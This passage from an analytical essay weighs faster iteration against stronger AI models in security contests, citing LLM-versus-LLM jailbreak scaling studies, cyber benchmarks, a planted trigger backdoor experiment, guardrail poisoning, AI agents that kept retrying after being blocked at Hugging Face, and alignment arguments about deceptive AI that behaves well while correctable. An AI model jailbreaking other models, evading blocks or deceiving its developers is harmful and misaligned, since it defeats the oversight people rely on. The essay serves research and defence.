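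Much of the other evidence supports him. Garrity found no surge in early exploitation, and Mandiant still traces the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and organisational failures. The weaknesses at Hugging Face included overly broad access and passwords or keys that stayed valid for too long, the kind of weakness Hutchins wants companies to fix. The agents weren't especially quick either. They took days, while one criminal in Anthropic's report, with AI help, got from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

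His point about falling times is weaker. The chart he uses starts in 2021, so it has very little data from before ChatGPT and can neither show nor rule out that AI caused the later decline. The Mythos Preview test is also a poor guide to what newer models can do. By July, OpenAI's agents had broken into a working company with its own security staff, although nobody has published what that attack cost to run.

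Unlike the agents in the newer cases, the old worms made huge numbers of attempts without learning from them, a difference Hutchins doesn't discuss. WannaCry still tries to spread with the exploit it used in 2017, which fails against any patched machine. The espionage group's agents changed the malware after being caught, and the agents at Hugging Face tried another route when they were blocked.

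Even that isn't entirely new. Hutchins mentions that criminals could already rent services that keep changing how malware looks. The espionage group seems to have joined the checking and the rebuilding into one loop that needs very little human work. Anthropic didn't report how much faster this made the group.

Hutchins calls attacks automated with AI "extremely rare". A few striking cases don't refute him, because Anthropic picked its examples for being unusual and the Hugging Face intrusion was an accident during a test. But if attackers adopt good AI systems on a large scale, he expects "all bets" to be off for companies that rely on AI to read their alerts.

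### Drones and jamming

The espionage group spied on drone makers, whose products are used in another contest where each side adapts under fire. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by radio, watching the picture from its camera. A jammer drowns out the radio link with noise. Drone units change frequencies, and the other side retunes its jammers to match. Both armies have also flown drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries a signal that radio jammers can't block.

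AI guidance is another response to jamming. The pilot picks a target and software on the drone tracks it through the camera, so the drone can finish its flight even if the link to the pilot fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, a unit needs one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. The estimate comes from the field, so better pilots or easier targets could account for part of the difference.

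Measured adaptation times are rare. Dan Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, gave the US Congress one in March 2024 for Excalibur, an American satellite-guided artillery shell. It hit its target about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russian forces had adjusted their jamming, it hit 6% of the time. Patt also said that a new weapon in Ukraine is most effective for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. He was arguing for faster military software updates, and his figures describe an earlier stage of the war.

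Excalibur resembles the published defences that researchers could take their time to break. It was an advanced weapon, but the soldiers firing it couldn't redesign its guidance, while Russian crews could keep adjusting their jamming until it worked. A drone unit can change a radio or load new software in a workshop near the front, so it can adapt much faster after a failure.

Faster iteration was only part of what helped the drones. Jammers eventually find a new frequency, but a drone that steers itself over the last stretch has no radio link there to jam, however quickly the jamming crew adapts. The other side has to counter it another way, such as by shooting it down or hiding the target. Even when the guidance software works, it changes little at the front until thousands of drones carry it.

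## Can a stronger model make up for slower iteration?

The argument for capability is that a side whose first attempt works, as with the self-steering drone, doesn't need a quick second attempt. If the gap in capability is wide enough, the weaker side may never succeed, however often it tries.

### How much is a capability gap worth?

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this question for jailbreaks in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They had language models try to jailbreak one another in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target, after removing the attacking models' safety training so that the attackers would cooperate. Each attacker worked on 50 harmful requests with up to four automated methods and up to 25 tries per request, and only the best method's result counted.

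Panfilov and colleagues measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Models with higher scores were better attackers and, mostly, harder targets. For any one target, the attack success rate depended on the gap between the two scores. If the attacker answers a share a of the questions correctly and the target a share t, then:

gap = ln (a ÷ (1 − a)) − ln (t ÷ (1 − t))

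The logarithms stretch the ends of the scale, so the step from 90% to 95% counts for more than the step from 50% to 55%. The fitted relation for a typical target was:

ln (success rate ÷ (1 − success rate)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

This is an S-shaped curve. The table applies it to an attacker that scores 62%, about the level of the strongest attacker in the study.

| Target's score | Gap | Predicted attack success rate with up to 25 tries | Rough number of tries needed to reach 31% |
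| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 38% | +1 | 72% | 7 |
| 62% | 0 | 31% | 25 |
| 82% | −1 | 7% | 121 |
| 92% | −2 | 1.4% | 660 |

The last column goes beyond the study by assuming that all requests are equally hard and that each try has the same chance of success. On those assumptions, each further step in the gap multiplies the number of tries needed by about five. A fast attacker could make up for one step, but two steps would take 26 times as many tries as an equal match. In practice, some requests are much harder than others, so extra tries would probably help less than this.

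Panfilov and colleagues used the curve to forecast how people would fare against future models, assuming a human attacker who scores 89.8%. The formula gives that person a success rate of 31% against an equally capable model, 11% against one scoring 95% and 2% against one scoring 98%. The AI Security Institute's experts have done better than these forecasts, finding a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. The study's attackers were limited to 25 tries and started afresh on each request, while the Institute's experts had no such limit and could reuse a trick that had worked on an earlier request.

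A general test score also doesn't fully predict how well a model attacks or resists attacks. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect the models' safety training was the reason, since Llama 2 was known for refusing too much and one Llama 3 model seems to have been trained against attacks. A weak model can therefore be hard to attack, and a strong one can still be vulnerable, as KataGo was to the ring attack despite its strength at Go. Among attackers, scores on subjects such as psychology predicted success better than scores on science and engineering did.

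One smaller experiment shows that an attacker with plenty of tries doesn't need to pick the best one in advance. Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker the same and changed the model that graded its attempts. A more capable grader raised the success rate when only the top-graded attempt counted, but the choice of grader made almost no difference when all 25 counted. The attacker still has to be able to write an attempt that works.

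### When extra tries can replace skill

If every try has the same chance p of success, and the tries are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in n tries = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A side with a 2% chance of success per try needs 35 tries to have a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once. A side with a 20% chance per try needs four, so the weaker side must try about nine times as often. For a 90% chance, the two sides need 114 and 11 tries, a ratio of about ten. In this simple case, speed and capability trade off at a fixed rate, and nine copies of a weak model working in parallel would do as well as one strong model.

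Learning from failure reduces how many more tries the weaker side needs than the stronger. Suppose the weaker side starts with a 2% chance of success per try and the stronger with 20%, and each failure adds one percentage point to that side's chance on its next try. The weaker side's chance of having succeeded at least once passes 50% on its 11th try, and the stronger side's on its third. The weaker side needs only about four times as many tries because one point is half of its starting chance but a twentieth of its opponent's. Yin and colleagues' eventual winners and losers had started from similar levels, so their data show that learning can lead similar competitors to different outcomes, but not how large a head start it can overcome.

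Faster iteration can't make up for a weaker model when that model can't do the task at all. This may not show in the model's average success rate. A model with a 20% chance per try against one target in ten, and no chance against the other nine, still averages 2% per try. But its chance of ever succeeding against a randomly chosen target is only 10%, and it nearly reaches that limit after 20 tries, so further tries add almost nothing.

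Long attacks widen the gap in another way. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and any mistake sends the attacker back to the beginning. If the weaker model gets each step right 80% of the time and the stronger model 95%, the weaker completes about one run in 1,260 and the stronger about one in five.

| Illustrative case | Tries the weaker side needs to pass 50% | Tries the stronger side needs | Ratio |
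| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% against 20% per try, no learning | 35 | 4 | 9 |
| Same start, each failure adds one point | 11 | 3 | 4 |
| 32 steps, any mistake means starting again | 875 | 4 | 219 |
| Weaker side can beat only one target in ten | Never | 4 | None |

But if the attacker can repeat a failed step, the weaker model finishes after an average of 40 step attempts and the stronger after 34. The stronger model's advantage shrinks from more than 200-fold to less than 20%. Capability therefore matters a lot when a defender throws an intruder out after each mistake, but persistence matters more when the intruder can stay and try again, as happened for days at Hugging Face.

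### Cyber tests with very large budgets

Tests of cyber skills now measure both variables together. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied how success depends on how much computing a model may use on a task. They included cyber results from the UK's AI Security Institute, where most of them work. Ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). Five models also attempted a simulated attack on a network, with 32 milestones and up to 100 million tokens. The models learned whether they had completed a task, but got no hints about partial progress.

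Larger budgets substantially improved the cyber results, which supports the view that persistence helps. But newer models usually gained more from a large budget, solving harder tasks more reliably, so a test with a small budget can hide much of the difference between two generations. A version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks from start to finish. Older models had also had large budgets, which suggests that parts of those networks were too hard for them, not just slow to complete.

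Giving both sides a larger budget therefore doesn't close the gap between them. The weaker side can catch up through persistence only if it has many more tokens than the stronger one and the task is within its ability.

How a side divides its tokens between attempts also matters. On five other benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, software and medicine, McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with several shorter ones on the same total budget. Splitting the budget worked best for answering self-contained questions and worst for tasks where the model acts in an environment that keeps its changes. The comparison didn't include the cyber tasks, but a break-in is more like acting in such an environment. If the result carries over, one attacker that builds on its own progress would do better than a hundred copies that each start from scratch with the same total budget.

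### Does size favour the defender?

Larger models are not reliably harder to fool. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested this mainly on models trained to classify text, for example as spam or not spam. The largest had about 1,500 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) as the smallest. On film reviews, one attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, the same attack worked better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures how much computing an attacker needs, also found that size alone doesn't reliably make a model more robust, while more computing for the attack predictably raises its success.

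Size helped more once the models were trained to resist attacks. Five rounds of this adversarial training cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models improved more per round, so they needed fewer rounds to reach a given level. They were also better at resisting attacks that appeared in a slightly different part of the text, though no model size reliably resisted attacks moved to the very beginning. But each round took so much more compute on a large model that the total was higher, even with fewer rounds.

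Howe and colleagues then asked how much compute each side needs to keep the attack success rate at 2%. At every model size they studied, when the defender doubled its training compute, the attacker could maintain that rate by less than doubling its own. If both doubled their compute, the attacker gained. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think the advantage could eventually pass to the defender if this continues, though their data stop well short of that point.

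Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used the same data to compare the cost of hardening a model with the cost of building it. The computing needed to push one attack's success rate below 10% grew in proportion to:

(number of parameters)^0.60

Among these models, one with ten times as many parameters needed ten times as much compute for initial training but only about four times as much for hardening. Hardening took about 0.3% of the initial training compute for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. This is encouraging for defenders with large models, but the attack had a fixed strength, whereas a real attacker can use more compute. The smaller models also trained for more rounds against attacks that got harder more slowly, which may have inflated the compute they used for hardening.

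In two of Canale's results, training on the right failure mattered more than model size. No model that had practised against a weaker attack reached the target against the stronger one, regardless of its size or how long the recorded training lasted. In a separate experiment, Canale planted a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger set off. A defender who knew the trigger removed the behaviour with 128 to 256 training examples at each of five model sizes. A defender who didn't know it succeeded at only one size, even with 4,096 examples, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. The set-up made the behaviour unusually hard to remove by accident, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

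### A stronger model is often a better learner

Howe and colleagues' larger models needed fewer rounds because they gained more from each one. The same may be true of models that plan their own attempts. If so, capability and learning per attempt are no longer separate quantities.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments. Each model worked on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate coding agent, the same for everyone, did the programming, which mostly kept coding skill out of the comparison. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on a single advanced chip and one experiment at a time. At least two human experts worked on each problem under the same limits, and their best attempt became the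 benchmark.

The result is a ratio:

compute multiplier = computing the expert needs to reach a score ÷ computing the model needs to reach it

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed less than half as much computing as the expert, though the 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Among the leading models of their time, the multiplier had doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months since.

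For an attacker or defender, a multiplier of 2.3 would help about as much as running every experiment 2.3 times faster. A side that upgrades its model may therefore seem to win through capability when much of the benefit comes from needing fewer rounds. A team can also credit fast iteration for quick progress that came from a better model choosing what to try.

Stronger models also keep making progress for longer without help. With GPT-5, 21% of runs improved their solution after the first 30 hours of computing, compared with 43% for Claude Fable 5.1. Older models such as o1 often got stuck near their first solution and kept adjusting its settings, so their later rounds yielded little new information.

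The multiplier doesn't isolate learning from failure, however, because a model that begins with an excellent experiment reaches the expert's score quickly even if it learns nothing afterwards. Swapping models partway through a run, so that a weak model inherits a strong model's first attempt and vice versa, could separate the effect of a good start from that of later learning, but Jaffe and Sherburn did not try this.

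The models also tested their results less carefully than the experts did. The best human researchers first measured how much a score varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time. In a real contest, a model with these habits could mistake a lucky success for a reliable method.

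The tasks in *TasteVal* returned clear scores quickly, and no one tried to make the feedback misleading. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. An attacker facing a platform that hides its blocks, or a defender who never hears about a successful jailbreak, is in an even worse position.

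### What a stronger model costs

Each try with a stronger model usually costs more. In the first row of the table of illustrative cases, the weaker side needs nine times as many tries, so the stronger model is the better buy only if each try costs less than about nine times as much. When both sides learn, that limit falls to about four times. When any mistake in a 32-step attack means starting again, it rises to more than 200 times. A buyer with a fixed budget would therefore choose many cheap tries for a simple task that tolerates mistakes, and a few expensive ones for a long task in which a mistake means starting again.

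More spending may also make a given model better. In *TasteVal*, making Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments raised its compute multiplier by 38% and its total cost by 53%, though the uncertainty interval around that gain includes zero. If longer thinking does help, a side can buy some of its capability for each attempt.

Withers (2025), of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in *Tipping the Scales* that attackers could gain an advantage if the best AI needs a lot of computing every time it examines a system. The defender's bill would then grow with the number of systems, while an attacker could pay to examine just a few. Conventional security software, by contrast, costs almost nothing to run once written, so a defender can use it everywhere.

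If a company has 1,000 systems and an AI search costs $500 per system, searching them all costs $500,000. An attacker who picks ten promising systems can search each just as thoroughly for $5,000, or spend ten times as much on each and still pay only $50,000. With a conventional scanner at ten cents per system, the company could search everything for $100, and the attacker would gain little by being selective. Focusing on a few systems matters only when searching is expensive and deeper searches keep finding more vulnerabilities.

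Falling prices weaken the argument but don't refute it. The price of a given level of AI capability had fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, according to Withers, but developers kept launching their newest models at high prices. After a year at that rate, the company could search everything for $50,000. But by then an attacker could be using a newer and more expensive model on the ten systems.

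Defenders can spread their costs in a way many attackers can't. One expensive search of a widely used program can protect everyone who installs the fix, and defenders can share what they learn more openly than attackers who need secrecy. Withers thinks AI has mostly helped defenders so far, and gives the attackers' case more space because a shift in their favor would be so disruptive, not because the evidence for it is stronger. The attackers' case applies best to a company's own unusual software, since nobody else will pay to search it.

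### When better defence gives the attacker more to gain

Spending on capability can also change what the other side's spending is worth. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models a contest in which attacker and defender each decide how much to invest in AI. The arms race ratio, R, compares what one more unit of investment would do for each of them:

R = increase in break-in risk from one more unit of attack ÷ decrease from one more unit of defence

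When R is below 1, the defender's next unit has more effect, and when it is above 1, the attacker's does. Attackers gain in two ways. AI makes their attacks stronger, and it lets them find ways around whatever the defender has already installed. Bono calls the resulting loss of defensive value the adversarial discount. The full formula has a term for each effect:

R = h′(1 + δds) ÷ (hδs) + |δ′|d ÷ δ

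Here d is the defender's investment, and s measures how much information the defender can use to spot attacks. h is the strength of the attack, and δ is the effectiveness of each unit of defence. Both h and δ depend on the attacker's investment, and h′ and δ′ are the rates at which they change as that investment grows. The second term, the erosion premium, is zero if the defender has invested nothing, because there is no defence to get around, and it grows as the defender invests more.

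In a simple example, the defender's early lead disappears quickly. If δ and s are both 1, h starts at 1, and the attacker's first investments raise h and lower δ at a rate of 0.5 per unit, then R = 0.5 + d before the attacker has invested anything. A defender who has invested nothing gets twice as much from the next unit as the attacker would. After half a unit of defence the two are level, and after a whole unit R is 1.5. Erosion causes half of this rise, and the rest occurs because each further unit of defence ordinarily adds proportionally less. The defence still lowers the risk of a break-in, but it also makes the attacker's next investment more worthwhile.

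Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two US Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, use a model in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* to show that detection loses value as attackers become more capable, so defenders must keep improving it. In the same model, removing a dangerous function altogether works against attackers of any strength. For example, a bank's AI agent can't be tricked into sending money if it has no means of sending it.

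Bono's main conclusion is that sharing information can matter more than buying capability. Suppose the defender has to watch N separate points of entry, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts, and divides a fixed capacity to analyse warnings among them. Let γ, between 0 and 1, be the degree to which a warning at one point helps detection at the others. Before either side has invested, the ratio is then:

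R = αN ÷ (δ₀s(1 + γ(N − 1)))

The starting values of h′ and δ are α and δ₀. With the same numbers as before and ten points of entry, R is 5 if each warning helps only where it arises, 0.91 if γ is one half, and 0.5 if every warning helps everywhere. Full sharing cancels the disadvantage of having more points to defend by raising learning per attempt, since an attack on one point, whether or not it succeeds, improves the defence at all ten.

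The model can't establish that sharing is the better investment, because it includes a cost for AI capability but none for sharing. In practice, connecting old systems or persuading rival companies to exchange data can be expensive. Bono also doesn't fit the formula to any real attacks. And because each side only chooses how much to spend, the model leaves out how many rounds each could complete before the other responds.

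## When does faster iteration fail or do harm?

A defender who iterates faster also sends out more updates, and any update can break the system it was meant to protect. On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of its customers' computers.

### 78 minutes in July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs on customers' machines and watches for signs of an attack. New versions go first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out small files that describe suspicious behaviour, so that the software can respond quickly to new threats. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), these files had to pass an automatic check, but the company began releasing them in stages only after the outage.

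At 04:09 UTC that day, CrowdStrike released a file meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. Windows machines that loaded it crashed, and the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* reports that the outage affected 8.5 million devices and disrupted sectors including airlines, banks, media and healthcare. Many machines crashed again each time they started, before they could download the corrected file, so someone had to repair them by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the company's Windows installations to be back online.

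CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount in a feature introduced in February. The feature let detection rules check 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. The tests and the first four rules sent to customers accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never read it. One of the July rules was the first to require a particular value. The program tried to read the missing input, and because part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. The automatic check had passed the rule because it was also written to expect 21 inputs.

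A defender can complete many rounds without a failure and still know very little about whether the next one will fail. CrowdStrike trusted the new file partly because of the four earlier releases, but none of them used the 21st item, so the company had learned nothing about it from them.

Afterwards, CrowdStrike made the program check that an item exists before reading it, and began testing every field with specific values. New files now go first to a small group of machines, then to larger and larger groups. At each stage the company waits and looks for crashes or a jump in false alarms. Customers can also decide when and where to install the files.

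Staged release gives up some speed for safety, and the right delay depends on how active the attackers are. Suppose one update in 1,000 crashes the machines that install it, at a cost of $500 each. Sending every update to all machines at once then costs an average of 50 cents per machine, and trying it on 1% of machines first avoids nearly all of that. Suppose a break-in costs $50,000, and a machine without the update has a one-in-a-million chance of a break-in each hour. Each hour of delay then costs an average of 5 cents per machine, so it's worth waiting up to about ten hours. In a fast outbreak, with a chance of 1 in 10,000 per hour, an hour's delay costs $5, and waiting more than about six minutes does more harm than good.

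A six-minute trial might have been enough to catch CrowdStrike's faulty file in July 2024, because the file crashed a machine the next time Windows sent CrowdStrike's program a notification of the relevant kind. If CrowdStrike had tried the file on 1% of the affected machines and stopped there, about 85,000 machines would have crashed. So the outage is a strong argument against releasing to everyone at once, but a weaker one against releasing quickly. Faults that appear gradually, such as a slow rise in false alarms, need longer trials.

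### Teaching a filter the wrong lesson

Retraining creates a different danger, because an attacker may have written some of the training data. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated this on SpamBayes, an open-source filter that learns from its users' mail. The attacker sends spam stuffed with thousands of ordinary words. Even if the filter blocks these messages, once it has learned from them it treats the ordinary words as signs of spam and starts to block legitimate mail. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes useless.

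The word weights described earlier show how so few messages can have such a large effect. Suppose a filter has learned from 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and a rare word appears in 5 of the spam messages and 25 of the legitimate ones. Its weight is −1.6, which makes a message look more legitimate. The attacker then adds 100 spam messages that all contain the word. It now appears in 105 of 5,100 spam messages, and its weight becomes +1.4. The same 100 messages can raise the weights of thousands of rare words at once.

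Nelson and colleagues also tried a narrower attack, in which the attacker trains the filter to block one particular message, such as a rival's bid for a contract, by sending spam that contains words the bid is likely to use. As a defence, they trained the filter with and without each new message and threw out those that made it worse at sorting known mail. This caught the messages stuffed with dictionary words but not the narrower attack, which targets a message that hasn't arrived yet.

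Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining was the only effective defense against spammers who pad their messages with innocent words. In the SpamBayes attack, the padding works because the filter retrains on it. Retraining every hour therefore helps a defender recover faster from the first attack but also lets the second take effect sooner.

Modern guardrails may make this worse because they learn so much from each example. Sangfor's system turns about 30 examples of a new threat into some 4,000 training examples, so each mistaken example could lead to more than 100 others. It also looks for threats that nobody has named by grouping unusual conversations and alerting staff when a group reaches 30. An attacker could send 30 strange but harmless messages, hoping the guardrail would learn to block everything like them. Ming and colleagues therefore kept a human check at the start of every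 repair, where staff decide whether a group is a real threat, a harmless change or noise. The check adds about two hours to a repair, a small delay for making the system hard to poison.

Training a guardrail on past mistakes can also cause new errors, even without an attacker. Ming and colleagues trained one version only on examples that the previous guardrail had got wrong or was unsure about. For gambling, this version had an F1 score of 90 and wrongly blocked 8.8% of harmless messages, compared with 99 and 1.5% when they included some of the easy examples. The previous guardrail's errors on gambling were mostly harmful messages it had missed, so training on them alone made the new version block too many harmless ones.

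Besides retraining on earlier examples, Sangfor's system checks each new version for forgetting. It releases a version without further work only if that version scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than five points on any earlier one. Each version starts from the same base model, so staff can discard a bad one without affecting later versions. But the system measures that loss against the previous version, so a guardrail could lose four points every round and still pass, though this didn't happen in Sangfor's six rounds.

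### Removing the weakness

A defender can sometimes avoid competing on speed by removing the weakness that attackers exploit. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Asymmetry* (2026) calls this deleting paths and recommends it alongside faster repair. An organisation might shut down a service it doesn't need, or separate two networks so that a break-in on one can't spread to the other.

Suppose a company has 20 independent paths into it, each with a 5% chance of being open on a given day. The chance that at least one is open is 64%. If the company repairs its systems twice as fast, so that each path is open half as often, the chance falls to 40%. Deleting ten of the paths instead has the same effect. But the company has to keep up the faster repairs for every new flaw, while keeping the deleted paths closed takes much less work.

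The choice of programming language can remove many paths of attack at once. The CrowdStrike crash came from a memory error, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. Attackers can often use such errors to take control of a computer. C and C++ allow them, but newer languages such as Rust are designed to prevent them. Rust would have stopped CrowdStrike's Falcon software from reading the missing item, although a program that stops abruptly in the core of Windows can still crash the whole computer.

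Google has been writing more of its Android phone software in Rust. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors fell below 20% of Android's security flaws for the first time. Their yearly number fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). Google found about 1,000 times fewer of these flaws in its Rust code than in the same amount of C and C++. Its developers also undid changes to Rust code a quarter as often and spent 25% less time reviewing them. Preventing memory errors therefore seems to have made Google's own work faster, although the comparison doesn't hold constant who wrote the code or what it was for.

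Even Rust doesn't prevent every memory error, because programmers can mark parts of a program as "unsafe" and must then guarantee some of the safety themselves. Bae (2026), in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, describes memory errors in Rust's core libraries, including some that ordinary safe code could trigger. A huge amount of old C code is also still in use. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Google used AI to replace giflib, an old image library, with a Rust version that was no slower, but that the translation still needed human oversight.

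Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. A proof can cover every possible input, including those nobody tested. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A separate program, the proof checker Rocq, verified the proofs. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

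| | What the proofs cover | What they leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 239 test programs built from the 123 libraries | Other ways of using the same libraries |
| Inputs | Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Failures | Crashes, memory errors and failed built-in checks | Wrong results that trigger none of these |
| Setting | One thread at a time, on a model of Linux and a RISC-V chip | Several threads, other kinds of chip, and errors in the model |

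Researchers are already working on some of these gaps. Most PCs and servers use x86 chips, which are harder to model than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), published a week after Anthropic's announcement, presents a proof covering a program's whole run on an x86 chip under Linux.

Wrong results are a harder problem, because someone has to say what the right result would be. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studies programs that break unwritten rules about how they should work. For example, an online shop might pay the same refund twice without ever crashing. Automated tools rarely notice these bugs. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best.

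Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that AI can also write a correct proof of the wrong statement. In one of their examples, an AI system had to formalise a false piece of arithmetic that began with 3^x = 5. It declared x to be a whole number, and because no whole number satisfies the equation, the false conclusion became provable. In another study they cite, the computer accepted 89.5% of an agent's formal statements, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning.

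The 123-library project reduced this risk by taking its requirements from existing tests and proving them about the compiled programs rather than about an AI-written summary of the code. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) guarded against it by keeping people in control of what the proofs had to show. Their agents built proofs for parts of a widely used compression library over 1,595 sessions. The results hold only if the software calling the library meets certain conditions.

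Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI makes verification easy enough, security may no longer depend on racing to patch the next flaw. Galois works on formal methods, so it has an interest in that conclusion. It may well be right about memory errors in code that rarely changes, though attackers could still steal passwords. But when developers change a program, they have to redo at least part of the proof, and users still have to install the verified version, with the same delays as ordinary patches.

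### Failures without a second try

Defenders can't learn from a break-in that nobody notices. Mandiant's median time to discover spies is about four months, and that leaves out every intruder nobody has found yet. Revising the defences every hour during those months wouldn't have helped much if the revisions were responses to other attacks. Defenders can make some break-ins easier to notice by planting a fake password that no honest user has any reason to try. They can also hire a red team to attack them and report which attacks worked.

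A defender also has to survive the failure. A company can restore damaged files from a backup and reset a stolen password, but it can't take back medical records that someone has copied and published. Suppose a fraction q of failures are fatal, meaning that they leave no chance to try again. After each failure the defender survives, there is a chance r that the defender removes the underlying weakness for good. If failures continue until one of these things happens, then:

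chance of an eventual fatal failure = q ÷ (1 − (1 − q)(1 − r))

| Chance of a lasting fix after each survived failure | If 10% of failures are fatal | If 50% are fatal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 53% | 91% |
| 50% | 18% | 67% |
| 100% | 10% | 50% |

Learning helps a great deal when most failures are survivable. But even a perfect learner can't bring the risk below q, because the first failure may be fatal. To lower the risk further, the defender has to prevent failures or make them less destructive.

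Some AI safety researchers fear that advanced AI will produce failures too severe to learn from. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people must get the goals of a dangerously capable AI right on the "first critical try", because a system able and willing to kill everyone would leave nobody to correct the mistake. Engineers usually solve hard problems by failing repeatedly, and he thought this one wouldn't allow that, though he didn't claim it was unsolvable in principle.

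John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, made a related argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He argued that people will probably fix problems they can see and survive, so the greatest danger lies where iteration fails, and safety research should concentrate there. Iteration could fail because AI improves very suddenly or deceives its developers. It could also fail for less dramatic reasons. For example, if developers train a system to produce answers that people approve of, they reward answers with problems people can't see as well as good answers.

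The usual reply is that smaller failures will come first and give warning. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI on human feedback, agreed with Yudkowsky in 2022 that there would be a first critical try, but he thought researchers could learn a lot about alignment before it. They can study weaker systems, deliberately produce failures such as deception in the laboratory, and test ways to fix them.

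Much of this disagreement is about r, the formula's term for the chance that a survived failure leads to a fix that also prevents the fatal one. The intrusion at Hugging Face is some evidence for Christiano's side, because people noticed it and both companies could investigate. The Go experiments are a reason to doubt his side, because after nine repairs KataGo still lost most of its games to the next attacker. A deceptive AI would be harder to learn from, because it might behave well for as long as people could correct it. So warnings are likely, but they may not be about the fatal failure.

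### Who pays for a failed attempt?

Bad updates mainly constrain defenders, because other people rely on the systems they protect. If an attacker's new program crashes, the attacker usually loses only one attempt, unless the crash alerts the victim. Poisoned feedback can hurt either side, since a platform that hides its blocks from spammers gives them false feedback too. Removing a weakness mostly constrains attackers, although attackers can also remove their own weaknesses, as with the self-steering drone.

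Unnoticed failure is also mostly a problem for defenders, because attackers can usually tell whether they have got in, though not always whether someone is watching. Which side risks irreversible failure depends on the kind of contest. A criminal working from another country can fail thousands of times and carry on, while the victim may never recover from one successful attack. By contrast, an insurgent whose attack fails may not get another chance.

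Attackers on the internet can often fail without losing much because they work anonymously, use other people's computers and choose targets that can't easily retaliate. If each try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and costs $1 in computing, a success costs about $1,000 on average. If the defender also blocks a $20 account after every failure, a success costs about $21,000. Blocking accounts would discourage the attacker about as much as making each try 21 times less likely to work.

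Some attackers already lose a lot when an attempt fails. A spy with a valuable zero-day has good reason to use it sparingly and iterate slowly, because a failed attempt can reveal the flaw to the software's maker. Defenders can encourage that caution by sharing what they learn from failed attacks, so that a method caught at one company stops working at others. They can also limit the damage from their own failures, for example by keeping backups out of an intruder's reach and giving each account as little access as possible.
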